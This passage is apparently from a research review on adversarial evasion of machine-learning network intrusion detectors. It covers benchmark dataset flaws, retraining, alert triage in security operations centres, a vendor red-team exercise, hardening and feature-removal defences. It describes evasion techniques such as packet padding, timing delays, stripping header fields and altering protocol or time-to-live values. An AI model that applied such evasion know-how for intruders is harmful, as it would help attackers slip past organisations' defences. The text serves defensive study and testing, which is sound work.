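elShehaby and Matrawy raise practical objections as well. Side signals vary with network load and hardware, and collecting enough measurements requires long access to the network, which increases the risk of discovery. Some defenders nevertheless take the possibility seriously. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* assumes that attackers can probe silently and continuously, and proposes changing selected traffic features over time to counter them.

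### What a day's retraining changes

An attacker's knowledge of a detector may go out of date. To test how quickly this happens, elShehaby and Matrawy retrained a neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine every day on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each day's training sample came from that day's records and all earlier ones. The attacker knew everything about the first day's model and used its gradients for attacks on that day and the next two.

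The table gives the results for PGD. Each cell lists accuracy first, then the detection rate for attacks.

| Model | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% / 100% | 75.0% / 50.1% | 94.6% / 89.6% | 92.9% / 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% / 100% | 58.4% / 92.0% | 93.0% / 96.9% | 97.1% / 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% / 100% | 15.0% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% |

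Every model's accuracy against FGSM and BIM was also back to at least 93% after one day. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

A linear model shows why this can work. Such a model computes a score from the features xᵢ and their weights wᵢ, and FGSM lowers the score of a malicious flow by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If retraining replaces the weights with w′ᵢ, the same change lowers the new score by

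ε Σ w′ᵢ sign(wᵢ).

The old change still pushes every feature in the right direction as long as every weight keeps its sign. If many signs flip, the effects partly cancel out, and the change may achieve almost nothing.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of evasion here because the researchers also altered the benign records in the test set. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58% on the first day mainly because it flagged altered benign flows as attacks. It still caught 92% of the attacks, and 99.5% when the researchers used FGSM, so retraining had little evasion to undo. Attacks did evade the ordinary neural network, and its recovery was incomplete. It had caught every attack before the alterations, but missed 10% of the altered attacks after one day and 14% after two. These figures don't fully support elShehaby and Matrawy's suggestion that attacking a constantly changing model becomes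 comparable to adding random noise.

The dataset probably makes retraining look more effective than it would be on an ordinary network. Different days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain different attacks, so each round of retraining added new attacks and may have moved the models' decision boundaries a long way. On a network where traffic varies little from day to day, retraining might hardly change the detector. Retraining on a fresh sample of the first day's traffic would have separated the effect of routine updates from the effect of new attacks. Three days are also too few to show whether the protection lasts.

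elShehaby and Matrawy chose a white-box attack on feature vectors to represent the strongest possible attacker, reasoning that a defence that works against it should also work against weaker ones. But an attacker limited to old gradients isn't the strongest possible. One with continuing access would compute new gradients after each update, and the experiment didn't test that. Nor does the reasoning extend to attackers who use no gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect blind changes to be largely unaffected by retraining, and someone who switches to a different attack tool isn't relying on the model's weights either.

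Alatawi's results suggest that the training data may matter more than the type of model. FGSM examples often fooled models of other types trained on the same records, but in the retraining experiment they mostly failed against a model of the same type trained on newer records. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different datasets and may have allowed changes of different sizes. If it holds, an outsider who knows the type of model but has no similar traffic is in a weaker position than one who has the traffic but must guess the type of model.

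Daily retraining also needs labels. The dataset supplied correct ones, but an operator would have to label each day's traffic. If the operator used the detector's own classifications as labels, attacks that evaded it would enter the training data as benign, and retraining could make the model more likely to miss them again.

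## What do detectors in service and recorded intrusions show?

Most detectors in the experiments so far were models that researchers trained on a public dataset and tested in isolation. An organization's detector is trained on different traffic, works alongside other security tools and passes its alerts to people. Verkerken and colleagues note that security operations centres, the teams that watch organizations' systems for attacks, increasingly use machine learning. Outside researchers seldom get to attack the detectors these teams use, so it is hard to know how far the laboratory results apply to detectors in service.

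### Errors in the benchmark data

Many of the experiments used the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined its packets, its labels and the source code of CICFlowMeter, and found errors at almost every stage of the dataset's production (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, 2021).

The most common error was splitting one TCP connection into two flows. Each machine sends a packet marked FIN when it has no more data, and the connection closes once both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and recorded the remaining packets, usually two, as another flow with the same label. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the dataset. A model that flags one has detected the end of a connection, which is unrelated to the attack.

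The dataset's makers also labelled every flow between an attacking machine and its victim during an attack as malicious, even if the attacker sent no data in it. Of 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing on a website, only 151 remained after Engelen and colleagues rejoined the leftovers and set aside the flows without data. The denial-of-service tool Hulk produced 230,124 flows, more than any other attack in the dataset, but it didn't work as intended. It asked the server to close connections that it should have held open.

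These errors affected what models learned. A random forest trained on the original data used reset packets to identify botnet traffic. It had learned to recognize failed connections, because the botnet's controller had rejected about two out of three. After the corrections, its detection rate for botnet flows rose from 45% to 99%, partly because the failed connections no longer counted as attacks. Its overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem, since it was 99% both times because benign flows vastly outnumbered botnet flows.

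Some later experiments, including Zaro's, used a corrected release of the dataset, but corrections can't add variety that the original traffic lacked. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined more than 65 classes of attack in seven datasets and found design faults in all seven. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page. In 97% of those flows, the server's response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had a response of that size. A random forest using only two sizes and a duration as features matched a published neural network on this traffic. A detector that relied on the response size would do very well on the benchmark but might miss the same attack on any other page.

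Few researchers seem to have noticed such problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading security conferences, that used these datasets, and found signs that researchers had examined the raw packets for only three of them.

### Evasion without an adversarial method

UNSW-NB15 has a similar fault. Two features, the protocol and the packets' time-to-live value, separate its attacks from its benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Neither feature has much to do with how the attacks work. The separation comes from how the dataset's makers built their test network.

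Flood and colleagues used this fault to re-examine the adapted version of JSMA from *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*. They changed every attack record to UDP and gave it a time-to-live value typical of benign traffic, which required no gradients or knowledge of the model. The table compares the success rates of the two methods on UNSW-NB15.

| Method | Neural network that supplied the gradients | Other neural networks | Decision tree |
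|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted JSMA | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Simple change of protocol and time-to-live | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple change, switching the protocol from TCP to UDP, doesn't produce a working attack, because most attacks that run over TCP can't continue over UDP. Flood and colleagues chose it because the rules in the original experiment allowed it. They couldn't repeat that experiment exactly. They accept that JSMA may be the better method elsewhere, but conclude that the question can't be settled with UNSW-NB15.

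The comparison weakens the case for gradient attacks without making detectors look any safer. Evading a model that relies on a quirk of its training data shows little about detectors without that weakness. But an intruder could evade such a model just as easily by accident, or with a small change of habit. In the password-guessing experiment, for example, a single option defeated most of the models.

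### Detection on unfamiliar traffic

The usual way of testing a detector also makes it look better than it is. An attack tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows in a few minutes. If researchers shuffle all the flows and set aside a fifth for testing, the test set will contain near copies of flows from the training set. A model can then score well by memorizing the training flows.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated typical experiments with this kind of split and then with a stricter one that kept each attack campaign whole. Under the stricter split, the models trained on all campaigns but one and were tested on the one left out. Where a dataset didn't identify its campaigns, Campos separated some of them by day.

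Campos concluded that detectors were substantially less capable than the benchmark results suggested. Models that only had to separate attacks from benign traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, but models that had to identify the type of attack often missed the rarer types. The stricter test not only removed the near copies but also required models to recognize unfamiliar tools, because the attackers in the CIC datasets used some tools on only one day.

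Scores fall further when the whole network changes. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a random forest that reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and another that reached 99.8% on TON IoT, a dataset that includes traffic from smart devices. Each scored below 40% on the other's dataset. If the task was to separate attacks from benign traffic, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models missed most attacks or raised huge numbers of false alarms, because a model can score below 50% by giving nearly everything the less common label.

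Other researchers have also found that detectors perform worse on a different dataset. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy on one dataset to chance level on others. In another study it reviews, changing datasets lowered the average F1 score by up to 30 percentage points.

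The results in *ConCap* are more encouraging. Most models trained on password guessing from one environment recognized the same attack in another. But these tests changed much less than a cross-dataset test, which replaces the attacks, the benign traffic and the equipment together. In *ConCap*, the attacker used the same tool with the same option, and the researchers measured false alarms on benign traffic from the network where the model had trained. An organization that trains a detector on its own benign traffic and adds attacks recorded elsewhere may therefore do much better than the cross-dataset scores imply, at least against attacks it has examples of.

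Detectors can miss new attacks that nobody has altered to evade detection. *ConCap* trained ten models on all the attacks in the corrected 2017 and 2018 datasets, then tested them on unaltered exploits for three vulnerabilities published in 2024. These affected a printing system, a map server and the GNU C Library, a basic component of most Linux systems. Each exploit ran under about 320 combinations of network delay, packet loss and other disturbances. The average detection rate never reached 60% and was below 25% in most cases.

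These rates are per flow, and the totals imply about 15 flows per run for the printing exploit, four for the GNU exploit and two for the map-server exploit. If a detector caught each flow with an independent probability of 25%, it would miss a two-flow attack completely 56% of the time, but a 15-flow attack only about 1% of the time. *ConCap* presents the experiment as a demonstration of its traffic generator and claims no general result. Still, the experiment suggests that evasion studies could usefully compare adversarial methods with ordinary new exploits. If a detector misses three quarters of the flows from an ordinary new exploit, an intruder gains little from an adversarial method that hides three quarters of an old attack's flows.

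### From a single flow to the whole system

A detector in service is also one of several defences. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes security operations centres that use detectors on both the network and individual machines, and where analysts review the alerts by hand. The network detector is often Suricata, which relies on rules written by people. Other software may group related alerts, such as those about the same machine or user account.

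These defences don't all examine the same evidence. An intruder who pads packets to change a flow's features still runs the same commands on the infected machine, where monitoring software can record them. An evasion that works against the flow model may therefore have no effect on the other defences.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including those that depend on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and takes time, so a spammer can't easily tell why an attempt failed. A network intruder faces much the same difficulty when several systems contribute to one decision.

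Even a weak detector can look formidable when an attack needs many flows. Suppose an attack consists of 100 flows and each evades the detector with a probability of 0.97. If the flows are independent, the chance that all of them evade it is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. On average, the attack sets off three alerts.

This calculation probably overstates the defender's chances, because flows from the same tool tend to evade the detector together or be caught together. Suppose the detector catches only 0.1% of flows in nine attempts out of ten, and 29.1% in the tenth. A flow's average chance of evasion is still 97%, but the whole attack now gets through 81% of the time.

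An alert also has no effect if nobody acts on it. If analysts investigate one alert in ten, each independent flow has a 0.3% chance of starting an investigation. The table shows the probability that the whole attack goes unnoticed under each assumption.

| How the flows evade detection | Any alert exposes the attack | Analysts investigate one alert in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 74% |
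| They tend to pass or fail together | 81% | 90% |

A per-flow evasion rate of 97% can therefore mean that an attack almost always fails or that it almost always succeeds. Another defence would improve the defender's chances. If monitoring on the infected machine caught half of all attacks, and its failures were unrelated to the network detector's, every figure in the table would halve.

The assumption that analysts skip most alerts is plausible for a busy centre. *Ruling the Unruly* analyses 30 million alerts from two customer networks over 11 months, or about 45,000 a day for each network. Those alerts came from written rules, so a machine-learning detector might produce more or fewer. Some centres use machine learning to sort alerts, but according to *Ruling the Unruly*, these tools often fail because the alerts they receive are poor.

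*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which measured alerts at a working security operations centre, cites a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% considered their team overwhelmed. The "benign triggers" of the title are alerts that match a rule correctly but concern activity the organization considers harmless. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of these may well dismiss a real attack that looks similar. Analysts might still notice three alerts about one machine if the software groups them, but could easily miss them among 45,000 if it doesn't.

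### A vendor's test on a copy of its detector

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One case in it sounds like direct evidence of evasion of a detector in service. Attackers evaded a deep-learning detector of command-and-control traffic, the messages that malware exchanges with its operator.

The attackers were security AI researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells such detectors. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise. keithmanville (2020) added the original description to an earlier form of the catalogue in December 2020, in *added palo alto case-studies*. According to that description, the team built a model from a published design and trained it on data similar to that used for the company's own product. The model performed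 about as well as the product.

The copy learned from about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious web request headers. It detected about 99% of malicious requests and had a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The team then removed header fields that command traffic doesn't normally need, queried the model and adjusted the requests until they evaded it. The model had classified known command traffic as malicious with more than 99% confidence, but it classified the altered requests as benign with more than 80% confidence.

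The change looks practical, because a malware author controls both ends of the connection and can usually leave out fields that neither end uses. But the record includes no infected machine that sent the altered requests, no server that answered them, and no number of queries. An outsider would need a very large collection of similar traffic to build such a copy.

Other catalogues make the case look more like an attack on the product. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, names the "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system" as the affected system, although it describes the copy. PromptRiskDB calls the copy a proxy for the target model, which could suggest a later test on the target, but the 2020 description mentions no such test.

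The same update to the catalogue describes another exercise by the company, on the domain names that botnets generate to contact their operators. Its researchers inserted one string into each name, and a publicly available detector's accuracy fell below 25% for all 16 botnet families they tried. They chose those 16 because they were the only ones, of the 64 families in the data, for which the detector originally recognized more than 70% of the names. Operators of the other botnets therefore had less need to alter their names.

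Palo Alto Networks has an interest in showing that such threats are real, and it chose which results to publish. But a company gains little by exaggerating a weakness in a model that resembles its own product. The results are credible evidence about those two models, though they don't establish that anyone has evaded a detector in service this way.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for signs that attackers outside the laboratory use adversarial examples. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

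They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that customers were using. In July 2022, the detector flagged roughly 9,000 web pages as uncertain, for experts to examine. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

These 9,000 pages would not include any adversarial example that the detector confidently scored as "benign". But an algorithm that looks for the smallest effective change tends to stop just across the model's decision boundary, where the detector is uncertain. If phishers had often used such algorithms, some of their pages should have been among the 9,000.

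Attackers may prefer familiar tricks because they take less effort. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages from a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries was a poor guide to how long the work took. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that researchers should include human effort when they estimate the resources an attack requires.

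All of this evidence concerns phishing and spam. A phisher can often check whether a page has been blocked, while a network intruder seldom learns whether the detector flagged the traffic. Gradient methods are therefore probably even rarer against network detectors, although this is an inference from a different kind of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

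Later papers repeat the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's work for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. elShehaby and Matrawy cite the 2023 paper similarly. Neither reports a new search, so these citations don't strengthen the evidence.

The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because an attacker can produce an adversarial example without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker computes nothing about the model's internals but still needs a way to tell which changes worked. Getting that feedback is the main difficulty in attacking a network detector.

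### How intruders avoid notice

Campos observes that organizations often discover real intrusions only after weeks or months. The delay alone doesn't show how the intruders went unnoticed, since the victim may have had no machine-learning detector or had one whose alerts nobody read.

Reports from security companies describe intruders' methods in more detail. Palo Alto Networks describes malicious communication that imitates legitimate software and uses valid domains. Rigaki and Garcia's trojan also imitated legitimate software, in its case Facebook chat, but an intruder doesn't need a neural network to do this. For instance, an intruder who copies stolen files to a popular cloud storage service connects to the same addresses as employees do. The defender can't block the service without disrupting their work, and the encrypted upload may look much like an encrypted backup.

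According to Palo Alto Networks, the imitation in its case study eventually produced anomalies that its tools could detect by combining data from the network and from individual machines. The company sells those tools, so its case studies are likely to feature intrusions that they can catch. The case study is reasonable evidence that intruders use such disguises, but weak evidence of how often the disguises fail.

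Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes ARTEX-assisted intrusions in which the attackers ran more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds, and left recognizable strings and internal identifiers behind. That pace suggests considerable automation. Huntress calls the signs noisy and explains how defenders can spot them.

An intrusion can leave many traces on the infected machine but few on the network. If the intruder sent all 270 commands through one encrypted connection, software on the machine could record every command, while a flow-based detector might record only one long flow. Huntress sells monitoring for individual machines, so it is well placed to find traces there and has a commercial reason to emphasize them.

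The ARTEX cases are too few to show whether AI-assisted intruders are usually noisy. An automated intruder could also work slowly, spreading the same 270 commands over 30 days at nine a day. A company that looks for bursts of commands will find fast intruders more often than slow ones, which makes fast intrusions seem more typical than they are.

### Why an evasion might leave no record

Incident records omit intrusions that nobody noticed. Even when a victim discovers one later, investigators who want to attribute it to an adversarial example have to show that a detector examined the traffic and missed the intrusion, and that the intruder altered the traffic to evade the detector. Many organizations don't keep packets long enough to check.

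Evasion could be fairly common and still leave almost no trace in a public database. To take invented proportions, if victims eventually discovered one successful evasion in ten, investigators identified the detector's failure in one in 20 of those, and one in five of those findings became public, a thousand successful evasions would produce one public report.

Failed attempts are hard to recognize too. If a detector catches a padded flow, the analyst sees an attack with unusual packet sizes but can't easily tell whether the padding came from a gradient calculation, a guess or the normal behaviour of the tool. The AI Incident Database would probably miss most such cases, because a company that suffers a break-in is more likely to report a data breach than a failure of its AI.

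The lack of reports is still some evidence that intruders rarely use adversarial algorithms against network detectors. If they often did, investigators would probably have found the software on a seized server or mentions of it in leaked messages by now. The lack of reports also fits intruders' incentives, since an intruder who can evade a detector with a new exploit or a different tool has little reason to train a surrogate model. Better defences against these simpler methods, or cheaper software for adversarial attacks, could change that.

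Defenders could collect better evidence than the public record offers. After discovering an intrusion, an organization that had kept the packets could run them through the detector version in service at the time. It could then run the intruder's tools with their ordinary settings and put that traffic through the same detector. If the detector caught the ordinary traffic but had missed the intruder's, the differences between the two would show which changes mattered. Only the intruder's files or messages could show whether those changes were deliberate.

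## Does hardening against unrealistic examples protect against realistic ones?

Hardening a detector usually means training it on altered attacks, correctly labeled, so that it learns to recognize them. Altered feature vectors take little computation to produce, but many of them describe traffic that could not exist. A defender needs to know whether training on these unrealistic vectors also protects the detector against traffic an attacker could send.

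Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether hardening against unrealistic examples protects botnet detectors, Windows malware detectors and text classifiers against realistic ones. They hardened one copy of each model with a fast, unrealistic attack and another with a slower attack meant to be realistic. They then ran a realistic attack on both copies and an unhardened one.

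Using unrealistic examples can save a lot of time. A realistic malware example took 45 seconds to produce and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds, so 1,500 examples took about 19 hours if realistic and three seconds if unrealistic. The gap was smaller for botnet records, where a realistic example took 0.95 seconds and an unrealistic one took 0.12 seconds.

### Botnet records

The botnet detectors were neural networks trained separately on three botnets from the CTU-13 dataset. The unrealistic attack, PGD, alters each feature without regard to the others. The realistic one, FENCE, changes the feature with the largest gradient and then recalculates the features related to it. For example, if it raises a packet count, it also raises the byte count. Every FENCE record followed the known rules for this data, and no PGD record did.

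The table shows how many examples each model still classified correctly after the realistic attack.

| Data | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News articles | 16% | 17% | 26% |
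| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

Hardening the botnet detectors against PGD's impossible records protected them as well as hardening them against FENCE's records did, and it barely reduced ordinary detection. The Rbot result deserves less weight because that detector scored a random botnet record above a random benign one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training on unrealistic examples can help because, as the theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues implies, a detector that resists every change within a size limit also resists the realistic ones within it. PGD finds only some of the harmful changes within that limit, so training on them helps if they resemble the realistic ones. Here, the two attacks' changes were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Both attacks also relied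 most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the two attacks were similarly aggressive, meaning they moved records a similar distance. But by their own figures, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD for Neris and Virut.

FENCE is also only partly realistic, because it edits feature vectors rather than traffic. Dyrmishi's team argues that the edited records can always be converted back to traffic, but did not convert any, and acknowledges that obeying the rules is necessary but not sufficient for realism. The team chose FENCE because they knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors, although Han and colleagues had already rewritten botnet packets. The experiment shows that training against a less realistic feature-space attack can protect against a more realistic one, but it didn't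 test altered traffic.

### Malware and text

The malware experiment used a more realistic attack, AIMED, which alters the program file itself. The researchers ran the altered files in an isolated environment to check that they still worked. Training on PGD examples raised correct classification by less than one percentage point, while training on AIMED examples raised it by 19 points.

This may be partly because the malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a neural network. But examples from MoEvA2, a search method that needs no gradient, did no better, even though they all obeyed the known rules for program files. Using four times as many examples didn't help either.

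AIMED's changes pointed in a different direction from PGD's, with a cosine similarity of 0.39. On average, PGD moved a program's features 2% of the distance to the nearest benign program, while AIMED moved them about 42 times that distance. Training a detector against small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand changes as large as AIMED's.

The results for the text classifiers fell in between. Training on misspelled words protected them against synonym swaps between an eighth and a third as much as training on synonym swaps did.

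A network attack could resemble either the botnet case or the malware case. Adding a few bytes or a short pause slightly changes a handful of features, so PGD training might protect against it. Making one password guess per connection changes the duration fivefold and also alters the server's side of the flow, so it is probably closer to the malware case.

### Later tests on network data

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested five neural network designs on CTU botnet data with 756 features and 360 rules. Their attack obeyed the rules and combined gradients with a genetic search. Three designs kept at least 94% accuracy under attack without any hardening. Adversarial training raised the fourth design's accuracy under attack from 41% to 94%, but left the fifth, TabNet, with 0.2% accuracy even on unaltered data. Unlike Dyrmishi and colleagues, they didn't compare training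 on realistic examples with training on unrealistic ones.

It does show that testing models on unrealistic examples is a poor way to choose one. Among models with standard training, a model's resistance to attacks that broke the rules was unrelated to its resistance to attacks that followed them.

The result also depends on the attack's search method. When Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran only the gradient part of the attack on the same five designs in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, accuracy on the botnet data didn't fall at all. Adding the genetic search cut TabNet's accuracy from 96% to zero, so a defender who had tried only the gradient method would have wrongly concluded that TabNet was safe.

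Researchers still publish defences tested only on altered records. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) trained a two-stage detector on examples from FGSM and a generative adversarial network (GAN). It detected 88% of the GAN-generated attack records on NSL-KDD and 91% on UNSW-NB15, but the researchers produced no network traffic. On NSL-KDD, three of the seven unhardened classifiers had a higher F1 score on the FGSM test than on the original data, so that test may not have been very demanding.

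### Leaving out the features that attackers can change

Another way to harden a detector is to remove the features that an attacker can easily alter. Han and colleagues found such features by attacking their own detector. elShehaby and Matrawy, in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, score them in advance, using correlations in the data and rules about how networks behave. Each feature gets five sub-scores:

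| What the sub-score considers | Value |
|---|---|
| Whether the feature is essential to the connection, such as an address, port or protocol | 0 if so, otherwise 1 |
| How many values it can take | 0 for one value, 0.5 for two, rising to 1 at 255 |
| How many other features (c) it is correlated with | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ |
| Whether the attacker can reach it | 1 for the attacker's own packets; 0, 0.5 or 1 for replies and counts across connections, depending on their correlation with what the attacker sends |
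| Whether changing it means changing the whole flow, as with a mean | 0.5 if so, otherwise 1 |

The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the five sub-scores, so a single zero makes it zero. A feature counts as high-risk if it scores at least 0.87, which is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, so one sub-score can be as low as 0.5 if the other four are 1.

The longest gap between the attacker's packets scores high because an attacker can lengthen it by pausing. If this feature is correlated with three others, its third sub-score is 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625. The other four sub-scores are 1, so the overall score is 0.5625^(1/5) ≈ 0.89. The destination address scores zero because packets sent to a different address would miss the target.

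Of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15, 25 score zero and 18 are high-risk. elShehaby and Matrawy trained detectors only on the zero-scoring features, and detection barely declined. The neural network's F1 score fell from 0.956 to 0.954 on UNSW-NB15 and stayed above 0.999 on a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

They also tried a version for detectors already in service, which replaces the risky features with typical values and needs no retraining. This can lower the detection rate, which fell from 99.7% to 31% for a support vector machine tested on a set of malware recordings. Adjusting the model's settings, including the alarm threshold, raised its F1 score from 0.44 to 0.82.

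To measure evasion, they used the random padding of Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, which alters packets, and two feature-space attacks that followed network rules:

| Attack | Model | Success before | Success after removing or masking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, TCP | Support vector machine | 22.5% | 0% |
| Padding, UDP | Support vector machine | 39.4% | 0% |
| Padding, UDP | Convolutional network | 38.4% | 0% |
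| C&W with rules | Neural network | 59.7% | 0% |
| ZOO (estimates gradients from queries) with rules | Boosted trees | 19.8% | 0% |

Padding had no effect on the other two models even before the defence. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of C&W to 3.9% and of ZOO to 0.8%, but generating the training examples took about 40 minutes for each attack.

The zeros for padding are almost guaranteed by the design, since a model that ignores packet lengths can't react to padding. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to change the remaining features, and some of those may be easier to change than their scores indicate. For example, the method treats counts across several connections as largely out of an attacker's reach, but an intruder who opens a new connection for every guess can raise UNSW-NB15's count of how many of the last 100 connections went to the same service and address.

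Flaws in the benchmarks may also explain why removing so many features hurt detection so little. The detector keeps the protocol feature because it scores zero, and Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and one other feature are almost enough to separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15. On a real network, a detector without sizes and timings might have much more trouble recognizing a flooding attack.

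### Looking for altered timing

A defender can also look for signs that someone has altered the traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* proposes two detectors for this. Both are a response to an attack in *PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that turns traffic into images so that methods from image research can alter it.

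Each PANDA image represents 235 packets. Each row uses 235 bits to encode one packet's addresses, ports, length and time since the previous packet. The attack applies FGSM only to the 32 columns that encode the time, to fool an autoencoder that stands in for the real detector. A program then converts the altered image back to packets.

One of the new detectors works on the image. It raises an alert if at least 16% of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. It caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered images and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. But on one device, a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service probes. The other detector, a small autoencoder trained only on packet gaps, caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered sequences, with one false alarm.

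These results don't show that either detector would catch a working evasion. The image detector was tested on altered images that existed only in memory. FGSM changed the bits by up to 0.5, which can leave a bit halfway between 0 and 1, a value that no packet can encode. Such values may have made the images easy to recognize, and real traffic wouldn't contain them.

The packet-gap detector examined images that the researchers had saved as packet captures. Saving them that way had already undone most of the evasion, so the detector probably flagged many attacks that the autoencoder would have caught anyway.

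The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker, who would know about the new detectors and try to evade them too. They acknowledge that such an attacker could keep the timing close to normal and alter other fields instead.

### What a defender should test first

A defender with limited time should start by launching a few common attack tools on an isolated network, changing an option or two, and passing the recorded traffic through the detector's own feature extractor. Every feature vector then comes from traffic that was actually sent, and the defender can check whether the attack still worked. This test may reveal large gaps for little effort, since changing one option made most of the models in the password-guessing experiment fail. Random padding and delays are a sensible next step because they require no knowledge of the model.

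PGD training takes little enough effort to try after that, but the defender should judge it by how well the detector catches the recorded variants, not by its results on more PGD examples. A small trial should be enough, since Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a few unrealistic examples bring no improvement, more won't help. If the variants move the features much further than PGD does, or in another direction, the defender should train on the variants themselves. Daily retraining can't replace this hardening when an intruder switches tools.

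Training on one variant may not help against another, so the defender should also keep at least one tool out of the training data and use it only for testing.
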